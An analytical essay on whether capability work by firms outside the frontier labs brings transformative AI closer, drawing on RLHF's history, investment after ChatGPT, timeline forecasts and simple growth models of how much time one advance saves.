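# Does developing new AI capabilities bring transformative AI closer, and should firms outside the frontier labs hold back?

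## The question and the terms it needs

A software company has to decide whether to build a better AI agent. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding a bug in a customer's code, fixing it and testing the fix. The company did not train the model; it pays OpenAI or Anthropic for each use. Its engineers have found a way to make the agent finish more jobs without help, customers want it, and a competitor may be working on the same thing. But the founders think AI capable of transforming the economy could arrive before anyone knows how to control it, and they do not want to speed up its arrival.

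Their choice turns on an argument that people who work on AI safety have long disputed among themselves. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Work that gives AI systems new capabilities brings transformative AI closer.
2. An earlier arrival of transformative AI is worse than a later one.
3. So those who can hold back from such work should hold back.

Whether new capabilities bring transformative AI closer is an empirical question about causes. The answer depends on what a given technique added, who took it up and how soon somebody else would have found it. The claim that it would be worse for transformative AI to arrive earlier mixes facts with values. It rests partly on a prediction that researchers and governments would use the extra years well, and partly on a judgement about how to weigh a danger to everyone against benefits, such as cures, that would come too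 late for some people. Some people think the benefits outweigh the danger. Whether firms should hold back is a further question of value, because it depends on how much a company must give up for an outcome it has little influence over.

Even if capability work in general brings the date forward, this company's work may not, because a competitor might release the same improvement two months later. The degree to which others would do the work if a given firm did not is usually called *replaceability*. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay in favour of restraint, considers this defence of capability work and rejects it. It argues that for anyone who sees more than a 10% chance that unaligned AGI leads to catastrophe, speeding up public progress towards AGI is "obviously bad", and only much stronger evidence than people usually offer could justify it. (AGI, artificial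 general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work; "unaligned" means that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.) The essay finds two justifications too weak: that others would do the work anyway, and that the hidden potential of existing models should be used up early so that it does not all come out at once later.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* takes nearly the opposite side. It coins the term "individual withdrawal" for when people worried about AI stay out of the field, or leave safety research unpublished, for fear of speeding up AI development, and it argues that nearly all such withdrawal is highly counterproductive. But it is mostly about people who give up useful safety work to avoid a side effect, while the other essay is about advancing capabilities on purpose. A company with a product to sell is closer to the case in the other essay,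 and it has a financial interest in believing that its own work changes nothing. Similarly, one adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* said that staff at labs building advanced AI tend to hold or develop the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy, and attributed much of this to motivated reasoning and conformity.

### Terms

A *capability* is something an AI system can do, or how reliably and cheaply it does it. An agent's capabilities have grown if it used to repair half the faults it met and now repairs nine in ten, or if it makes the same repairs for a tenth of the price, even though it does no new kind of task. Capabilities grow unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same systems can answer expert-level mathematics questions but have trouble counting the objects in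 a picture. A gain in one ability therefore does not necessarily bring us closer to AI that can do everything.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An example would be a system that does all office and research work better than the best human experts, so that decades of invention might take only a few years. Writers differ on the threshold, and many forecast AGI or "superintelligence" instead. They also differ on whether to date its arrival from when a laboratory first has such a system or from when the rest of the economy has put it to work.

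A *timeline* is a forecast of when transformative AI, or a stated milestone on the way to it, will arrive. Forecasters need to state the milestone because people who compare timelines are often talking about different things, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones carefully. Its August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), covered the "automated coder". The leading AI company has one when it would sooner fire its human software engineers than go without AI in coding. A more demanding milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather keep its automated researchers and no humans than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In August Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expects the fastest progress, gave even odds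 of reaching this second milestone before 2029. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it likely in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

The forecasters changed their minds mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They had learned something, which is different from a *shift in the arrival date*, meaning how much earlier or later an action makes transformative AI arrive than it would have otherwise. People say that "timelines got shorter" in both cases, but the argument for holding back is only about the shift, which can't be inferred from a revised forecast.

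A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable general models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Every other company or group is an *outside firm*. These include developers who train models slightly less capable than the leaders', university groups that publish methods, suppliers who sell training material to the labs, and firms like the one with the agent, which build products on someone else's model. Their customers also count as outside firms.

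*Compute* is the computing power that goes into training, testing and running AI models: for example, the thousands of chips that a lab sets aside for months to train a single model. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute. A training method that reaches last year's score with half of last year's chips is an example. Anthropic has sometimes called such improvements "compute multipliers", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how the two quantities combine:

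effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A lab that doubles its chips and also finds a method twice as efficient thus has four times the effective compute. Few outside firms can afford enough chips to add much to the total, but they can contribute more efficient methods, because an idea may come from anywhere. As Cotra notes, though, testing ideas also takes compute, so a small firm may have a good idea and no way to find out whether it works in a large model.

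### How work done today could move the date

The most direct route is knowledge that others reuse. If the software company publishes its method, every lab can try it, and even if the company keeps the method secret, its product shows competitors that the capability is possible. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* therefore says researchers should publish no capability results, not even an announcement that something works that leaves out how. It concedes that secret work also shortens timelines because information leaks, but potentially by much less.

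Frontier labs act as if this route were real. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, it said, the information "could accelerate other AI developers". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, spoke of the risk of handing others "a road map" and also called the material commercially sensitive. A company would guard such secrets whether or not it feared a faster race, so the redactions are good evidence that rivals could use the knowledge, but we can't infer much from them about how many months it would save.

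Work can also move the date by attracting investment. A striking demonstration may persuade investors that the whole field is worth more than they had thought, and some of the money they then invest pays for chips and researchers at companies that had no part in the demonstration. This effect should fade with repetition, because once investors expect agents to improve every few months, one more improvement gives them little new information.

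Ordinary sales can also help fund a frontier lab's next model, because the agent's maker pays the lab that runs the current model each time the agent does a job. If the contract allows it, the lab may also train on records of what users asked for and where the model failed. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues used revenue as one of two new ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder will need. However, revenue can be a useful sign of capability without driving it.

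A good product from one firm can also push a competitor to release sooner, spend more or test less. UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public-policy school, describes a formal model of such a race that the political economist Wioletta Dziuda worked on. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, so development goes faster and harm becomes more likely. This result depends on the assumption that being first brings an enormous reward. The model fits companies trying to build AGI, but it fits a maker of agents only if a frontier lab sees that maker as a threat and speeds up in response.

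The remaining route is AI that helps to build AI. If engineers at a frontier lab use the company's agent to write code and run experiments, a better agent speeds up the lab's research, and the lab's next model may in turn improve the agent. This effect depends heavily on what the agent is for, since an agent that repairs software could contribute far more to AI research than one that books restaurant tables.

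### Advancing a capability and applying one

Many people who worry about AI distinguish between advancing the frontier, which they think is dangerous, and building products with existing models, which they think is harmless or nearly so. The distinction is useful. A firm that uses an existing model to sort invoices is applying a capability. It learns nothing that would help a lab train a stronger model, so it does not bring transformative AI closer by adding to what labs know.

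The line is harder to draw with agents. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which gives the model tools, keeps notes for it and makes it try again after a failure. Better software can let the same model finish tasks that it could not finish before, which is a new capability by the definition above, even though nobody has trained anything. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists this software among the four drivers of recent progress, alongside the initial training of models, further training by trial and error, and letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Bengio and colleagues likewise found that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. So the company's engineers may well be advancing a capability, even if they see themselves as building on other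 people's models.

A pure application can also bring transformative AI closer, because the firm selling it pays a model supplier. If the invoice firm has a million customers, it may add more to its supplier's budget than a clever research paper would. So whether work is new is a separate question from whether it affects when transformative AI arrives.

### How much time is at stake

AI progress has sped up over the past year, and forecasts now range from months to decades. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It attributed most of the current speed-up to AI doing part of the research. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, reports that Paul Christiano, a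 former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, thinks it plausible that AI systems could seize control within six to twelve months, though he stresses how uncertain this is. Lifland and colleagues, who forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*; in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, that he puts the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and that his median date for full automation is 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's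 expert panel has a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, under a strict definition that requires AI to beat professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost.

Differing definitions explain only some of this spread. Asked about AIs beyond any human expert before 2029, Kokotajlo says more than 50% and Erdil says about 20%. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and Todd found that superforecasters (people with a strong record in predicting world events) had underestimated AI progress the most over the past 18 months, though AI experts had underestimated it too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites figures from inside OpenAI and Google that point the other way. The real tasks that AI completes there are much shorter than benchmark trends would imply, and at OpenAI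 their length grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predicted. He had almost no such data from Anthropic. METR's figure rests on benchmarks, so Naam and METR could both be right about what they measured, and benchmarks may be a poor guide to the messier work on which transformative AI depends.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, the founders have perhaps a year left to prepare, and a single month is a large part of it. The slow routes would then hardly matter, because money raised today takes a while to become working data centres. The effects that counted would come from things a lab can use at once, such as a method or a better coding agent. If Erdil's estimate of 2040 is nearer the truth, a month is less than one per cent of the remaining time. Investment would have years to take effect, but competitors would also have years to develop the same agent.

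## How the release of ChatGPT changed investment in AI

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on the web. Some people who worry about AI believe the release brought transformative AI closer by making Google compete harder and drawing billions of dollars into AGI projects. They also partly blame safety research, because OpenAI's Alignment team had adapted the training method that made the chatbot usable. ChatGPT is the best-known case of a demonstration that attracted money to a whole field, and enough time has passed to compare the trends before and after its release.

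### How RLHF works

The method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages rather than to help people. If a user asked it for a letter to a landlord, it might add more similar requests, because a web page could have continued that way.

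The team hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to a sample of prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. Four further steps then produced the model that the team called InstructGPT:

1. *Sample answers.* The partly trained model wrote several answers to the same prompt.
2. *Collect comparisons.* A contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons between pairs, so the team got a lot of information from each one. It used about 33,000 prompts for this purpose.
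3. *Fit a reward model.* The team trained a second model to score answers, so that the answer people preferred would get the higher score.
4. *Train against the reward model.* The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody had to read these answers.

The reward model turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

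probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the fourth step the team also subtracted a penalty when the language model drifted far from its starting point. Without this penalty, training tends to produce answers that the reward model rates more highly than people would.

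The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. On tasks that called for answers based only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, so the results did not merely reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model.

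Ouyang and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks if the user prompted it carefully. RLHF made those abilities available to people who had never written a prompt, as a public chatbot must. The same training served a safety goal, making the model do what its user intended, and also made the model much easier to sell.

### The release and the reactions to it

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on a free website where anyone could talk to the model. The decision to release it this way probably had a larger effect on investment than the safety research on RLHF, although OpenAI could hardly have released a popular chatbot without that research. RLHF alone did not set off the investment boom. OpenAI was selling access to InstructGPT from January 2022 and to GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, from March, according to Epoch AI, a research group that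 tracks trends in AI. Software developers could use both for months before Google raised any alarm. Anthropic also trained a similar chatbot in 2022 but kept it private, and it attracted little attention.

Google reacted within weeks. Managers declared a "code red" and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, redirected several teams to speed up AI development, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. On 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Google launched a test version of its own chatbot, Bard (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). By April Pichai was planning to add a chatbot to Google's search engine. Google was also considering closer ties between its two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain (Crouse, 2023, *Google CEO says ChatGPT AI rival is coming*).

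Microsoft, which had backed OpenAI before the launch, announced a further investment in January 2023 that press reports put at $10 billion. Its capital spending rose 45% that year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*. Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for lasting assets such as data centres and the chips in them. The other big spenders did not increase theirs at once. Amazon told investors to expect a little over $50 billion of capital spending in 2023, down from $59 billion in 2022 (S&P Global, 2023). Amazon's warehouses account for some of that fall, but Platformonomics found that spending also fell at Amazon's cloud business and at Meta, and was roughly flat at Google.

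The large increases came in 2024, when capital spending rose 63% at Google and 40% at Meta and doubled at Amazon's cloud business. Together with Microsoft, these companies spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Even Google, which had the money and knew how to build data centres, needed more than a year after its "code red" to speed up construction substantially.

Money also went to companies that had no part in ChatGPT's release. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But by then Anthropic had large revenues of its own, so most of that increase can't be credited to ChatGPT.

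### Which trends changed, and when

The earliest change appears in the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total capital spending was flat or falling at several of the largest buyers in 2023, which suggests they paid for AI chips partly by cutting other spending. ChatGPT was not the only cause of the growth in capacity. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Nvidia was also selling a new chip, the H100, which did more computation than its predecessor, so capacity would have grown somewhat even on a constant budget.

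Whether total capital spending departed from its earlier trend depends on where the comparison starts. Rough figures from Voronoi put the spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, or about 32% growth a year. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, which adds Oracle to the four, finds growth of 70% a year since March 2023. But most of these companies were holding back spending in early 2023, so growth measured from then looks steeper. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* starts in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT, and finds a rise of almost 180% over three years, or about 41% a year. Spending seems to have sped up, but perhaps by much less than the 70% figure implies.

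The compute used to train the largest AI models shows no clear break from its earlier trend after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI found that this compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024. It tested the trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. At fourfold growth a year, the largest model of December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, should have taken 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra, which Google released that month, took 5 × 10²⁵.

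This is only weak evidence that nothing changed. For the period after February 2022 alone, the estimate is 4.4-fold growth a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8, so growth could have accelerated a lot. The data also end before most of the data centres that companies began building in response to ChatGPT could have opened.

AI capabilities began to improve faster only in 2024. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was the arrival of "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Scores jumped when these models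 appeared, and reasoning models' scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be smaller in other areas.

A new way of training models thus explains the timing better than the release of ChatGPT sixteen months earlier. The two are partly connected, because reasoning models came with more reinforcement learning and more computation for each answer, and both need chips. Chip purchases in 2023 may have helped labs develop the method sooner, but nobody has shown that they did, and the labs might have obtained the chips they needed anyway.

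### How soon a rival would have released a chatbot

Google had two strong language models in early 2022 and released neither. On Epoch AI's index, its PaLM scores 114.6 and DeepMind's Chinchilla 111.0, against 118.6 for GPT-3.5. At the pace of those years, the gap between PaLM and GPT-3.5 amounts to about six months of progress, and the margins of error overlap. Google lacked a product that it was willing to show the public. NDTV reported that Pichai said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because the version it had still caused too many problems.

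Google's chief executive had an obvious reason to make the missed opportunity look small, and with a profitable search engine and no rival chatbot, the company could have gone on fixing problems for a long time. Still, Google had most of what it needed, since Bard appeared within ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. Anthropic was close too, and by July 2023 it had released Claude 2, which scores slightly above GPT-3.5 on the same index. The Decoder reports that no rival overtook GPT-4 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year after GPT-4's release. All these companies were hurrying because of ChatGPT and would probably have been slower without it, so a comparable chatbot would likely have taken between a few months and a year to appear.

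A substitute for ChatGPT might also have had less effect on investment. Google would not have declared a "code red" over its own chatbot, and a cautious launch to a limited number of users might have impressed investors less. So even if Google would have released a similar product six months later, the rush of investment might have been smaller or delayed by more than six months.

### Earlier spending and faster spending

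A demonstration can affect investment in two ways. A *level effect* brings spending forward, but it then grows at the old rate, so the whole path shifts earlier by a fixed amount of time. A *growth effect* makes spending rise faster in every later year, so the time gained keeps increasing. Suppose computing capacity doubles every year, and a demonstration makes it grow 2.5-fold every year instead. A project that needs ten times today's capacity then becomes possible about ten months sooner, and one that needs a thousand times today's capacity almost two and a half years sooner.

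The chip figures seem to show a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Capacity surged in 2023 and then settled at a doubling about every nine months, the same rate that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found for the most powerful AI machines. If additions to capacity had grown at that rate in 2023 too, or 2.5-fold over the year, they would have ended the year at less than half their actual level and taken about eleven more months to reach it. Eleven months probably overstates ChatGPT's effect, because GPT-4 and the H100 contributed to the surge, and a rival's chatbot could have started a similar one within the year. The arrival of transformative AI would shift by even less if progress also depended on ideas that more chips do not supply.

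Capital spending looks more like a growth effect, since it has risen unusually fast for about three years, but it can't keep doing so indefinitely. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a further acceleration in building would require dramatic economic changes. If spending levels off at the most the economy can support, faster growth now only gets it to that limit sooner, and the growth effect eventually becomes a level effect. But if transformative AI arrives before spending levels off, all the extra spending up to then will have helped bring it closer.

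The data can't show how much of that extra spending is due to ChatGPT. Companies that ordered chips in 2025 had also seen GPT-4, reasoning models and several years of rising sales, any of which could have persuaded them to buy. New products are now much less likely to surprise investors. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected from the existing trend that the five big spenders would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One quarter is a limited test because companies commit such money well in advance. Still, a somewhat better agent from a small software company is very unlikely to change plans of that size.

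## How far one advance moves the date

The software company's agent would add very little to what AI can do. Its founders might still worry that a small gain today will compound into a large one by the time transformative AI arrives. Paul Christiano and his critics argued about this in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI. Critics said it had made AI more profitable and so hastened dangerous AI. He replied that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' revenue, that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it did matter. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years, and had perhaps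 brought powerful AI a few days closer.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, answered in February with *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*. The essay includes a graph of two exponential curves, one of which gets a small boost early on and reaches the first "lethal" AGI much sooner than the other. Conjecture argued that even if somebody else would have developed RLHF eventually, taking small steps slightly earlier can have large effects later.

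Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, objected in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the boost in the graph was not small. It brought the date forward by a third to a half of the time remaining, so it equalled all the progress everyone else in the field would make in that time. He thought a researcher might need to find a training method that gave GPT-3's performance for the compute of GPT-2, its much smaller predecessor, to have such an effect. Another commenter redrew the curves on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, and the two lines ran parallel. If the boost brings AGI in ten years instead of fifteen, it added five years of progress on the day it happened.

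Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound, and gave an example with money. If a discovery brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI and that sum grows by 20% a year, it will be far more than $2 billion after ten years (about $12.4 billion). But if the whole field invests $100 billion a year and this also grows by 20% a year, then after ten years the field will invest $619 billion without the discovery and $632 billion with it. The gap in dollars will have grown sixfold, but it will still be 2% of the total, and the field without the discovery will still be about 40 days behind.

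### The value of a one-off gain

Shah put the point as an equation. Let C be the level of AI capability, on some scale such as effective compute, and suppose that

dC/dt = kC

which means that capability grows at a rate proportional to its current level. In that case, he wrote, there is nothing to gain by thinking about compounding. To find out how much an advance shortens timelines, one estimates how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress now.

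This holds for more than exponential growth. Suppose only that the rate of progress depends on the current level in some way, which we can write as dC/dt = f(C). A small step dC then takes a time of dC/f(C), and adding up the steps gives the whole journey:

time to the target = ∫ dC/f(C), from today's level to the target

An advance that lifts capability at a stroke from today's level to a slightly higher one removes the first part of that sum and leaves the rest unchanged:

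time saved = ∫ dC/f(C), from today's level to the new level

An advance brings transformative AI closer by exactly the time the field would have needed to make the same gain without it. The time saved is the same whether transformative AI is two years away or twenty.

For exponential growth the formula becomes

time saved = doubling time × log₂(new level / old level)

If capability doubles every year, a 1% gain equals about 5 days of progress (365 × log₂(1.01)). A 10% gain equals about 50 days, and a doubling equals a year.

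Compounding adds nothing under exponential growth, and it adds nothing under hyperbolic growth either, where each doubling takes less time than the one before, because the rate of progress still depends only on the level of capability. One commenter accepted the first point but thought compounding might matter under hyperbolic growth. Suppose the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. A 1% gain today then saves about a week, and the same gain after the next doubling saves half a week. The early gain saves more time only because the field is slower today and would have needed a week to catch up. The same reasoning applies to the S-curve that Conjecture mentioned, in which growth looks exponential until a line of research runs out of ideas. Near the top of the curve, where progress has almost stopped, a modest gain could save years. The reasoning also applies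 to AI that does AI research, as long as the help it gives depends only on how capable it is.

Christiano's guess about his own work fits this rule. If he sped up progress by 0.3% over four years, he moved the field ahead by 0.3% of that time, or a little over four days.

### Inputs that grow on their own schedule

The rule fails if progress also depends on the date. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and a better training method does not make them open sooner. Suppose that each year training compute grows fourfold and better methods double what each unit of compute can do, so effective compute grows eightfold. If somebody publishes a year's worth of progress in methods all at once, effective compute doubles immediately. It would have doubled in four months anyway, so the publication brings the date forward by four months. Christiano had this kind of effect in mind when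 he guessed that making AI look a year better now would speed up overall timelines by only half a year.

The time a gain saves also depends on how fast capability is doubling when transformative AI comes within reach. The 1% gain saved 5 days because capability was doubling every year. If more chips and researchers arrive on schedule and capability is doubling every six months by then, the field can make up 1% in under 3 days, so the gain will have saved only that much time. If money runs short and doubling takes two years by then, the same gain will have saved more than 10 days.

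Competitors can reduce the shift in the arrival date further. The 5-day estimate holds only if a firm's 1% adds to what everyone else achieves. If a rival would have found the same method two months later, the field stays ahead of where it would have been only if the rival's engineers use the time they saved to find something else. The shift is therefore between nothing and 5 days, depending on what those engineers do.

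Conjecture objected to reasoning of this kind because, if every safety researcher thought that way, their small accelerations would quickly add up. They would add up, but only linearly. If a hundred groups each bring the date forward by half a day, it moves by about fifty days, and no group's half-day does more harm because of the others. Shah argued separately that the defence that others would do the work anyway can show that the harm is small, but gives nobody a reason to do capability work.

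### Advances that raise the growth rate

An advance may also make all later progress faster. A better coding agent, for example, could help a lab's engineers every day from now on. If an advance raises the rate of progress by a fraction r for good, the remaining journey takes 1/(1 + r) of the time it would have taken, so

time saved = time remaining × r/(1 + r)

A lasting rise of 0.1% saves about nine hours with one year left, about a day and a half with four years left, and about five days with fourteen years left, which is as much as the one-off gain of 1% saves. So the founders' view of timelines matters here, though it did not for one-off gains.

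Much larger rises do happen, as when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI detected that speed-up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checking how well each predicted the later part. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, but several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the size of the change is uncertain. On the fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions labs have not been training them for, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers also made several changes within the same few months, so it is hard to credit any one invention with the speed-up.

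If several labs are close to such an invention, the first to publish it only brings it forward. Suppose an advance multiplies the rate of progress by m and would otherwise have come a time τ later. The field gains an extra (m − 1)τ of progress at the old speed, which it could have covered at the new speed in 1/m of that time:

time saved = τ × (1 − 1/m)

An advance that comes six months early and doubles the rate of progress brings the date of transformative AI forward by three months. If it instead triples the rate, the date moves by four months, and if it raises the rate by only 0.1%, the date moves by about four hours. However large the advance, the date cannot move by more than the six months by which the advance came early.

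The history of other technologies gives some idea of how often a jump comes with a lasting change in the rate of progress. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which the research group AI Impacts published in 2015 and updated until 2020, looked at 38 trends, from bridge spans to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, the same unit as in the formulas above. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress each.

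Some of the jumps preceded much faster progress. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. The airspeed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it in 1956, and by 129 miles an hour a year after that. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it.

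Other jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes how the Egyptians went from structures about 13 metres tall to a pyramid of 146.5 metres within about a hundred years. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Grace thinks a jump is often only the beginning of a more basic change in the growth rate, as with the first pyramid.

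We can't infer from these cases how often a new AI method will raise the growth rate. The group chose trends that it expected to contain jumps, so its counts are at best an upper limit for technology in general. Faster progress after a jump also doesn't prove that the jump caused it, since one discovery in physics may have caused both. The collection included two AI trends, and neither contained a jump worth more than ten years of progress. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rates in an image-recognition contest, which showed no such jump when AlexNet, a neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up the approach, won in 2012. However, there were only two earlier years to compare that result with.

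### Does progress slow after a big advance?

Christiano mainly argued in the exchange that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because researchers use up easy ideas sooner and the other inputs have to catch up. A researcher from AI Impacts replied in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* with the group's unpublished comparison of two simple models of how technologies improve.

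In the first picture an underlying trend drives progress and depends only on time. Each new system lands somewhat above or below a curve such as

G(t) = G₀ × e^(At)

where G is how good a typical system is at time t, G₀ is its starting value and A is the growth rate. A system far above the curve is then a lucky draw. Later systems will fall back towards the trend, so the field will seem to slow down for a while, and transformative AI will arrive when it would have arrived anyway.

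In the second picture, advances come at random times and in random sizes, with no underlying trend, and each builds on what already exists. A large advance does bring the target closer, because the field keeps the gain and continues from there at its usual pace.

The group looked at data on AI and other technologies and concluded that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. This is evidence for the view that advances accumulate and a one-off gain keeps its full value, and it is evidence against Christiano's claim.

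This result is not strong evidence. The researcher called the work extremely preliminary, with a small and probably incomplete dataset and no rigorous statistics. The comment's description of the test is also confusing, because one sentence seems to contradict the conclusion drawn from it. Most of the data followed exponential trends, so the result may not apply to a technology nearing the flat part of an S-curve. The group also did not test the model that the researcher found most realistic, in which a field has a limited stock of ideas and each advance uses some of them up. That model could produce the slowdown that Christiano expected. Despite the data, the researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right.

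### Estimates for ChatGPT

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also discussed a real case, the release of ChatGPT, with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared. Habryka estimated that the release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was far too high until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting AI investment. Habryka put the total for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept.

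Christiano guessed that a rise of this size would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI one to four weeks closer in total. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT drew in would go to work aimed more directly at AGI than most AI investment, which might make each dollar three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI. He also gave some weight to the possibility that the release had greatly intensified the race between companies.

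The formula for one-off gains gives a rough check. If investment grows by 40% a year, ChatGPT permanently raised it by 2 to 5%, and nothing else limits progress, the date moves by between three and seven and a half weeks. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks is lower because he expected other inputs, such as trained people, to limit what the money could do. Habryka's estimate is higher because he did not treat all dollars alike.

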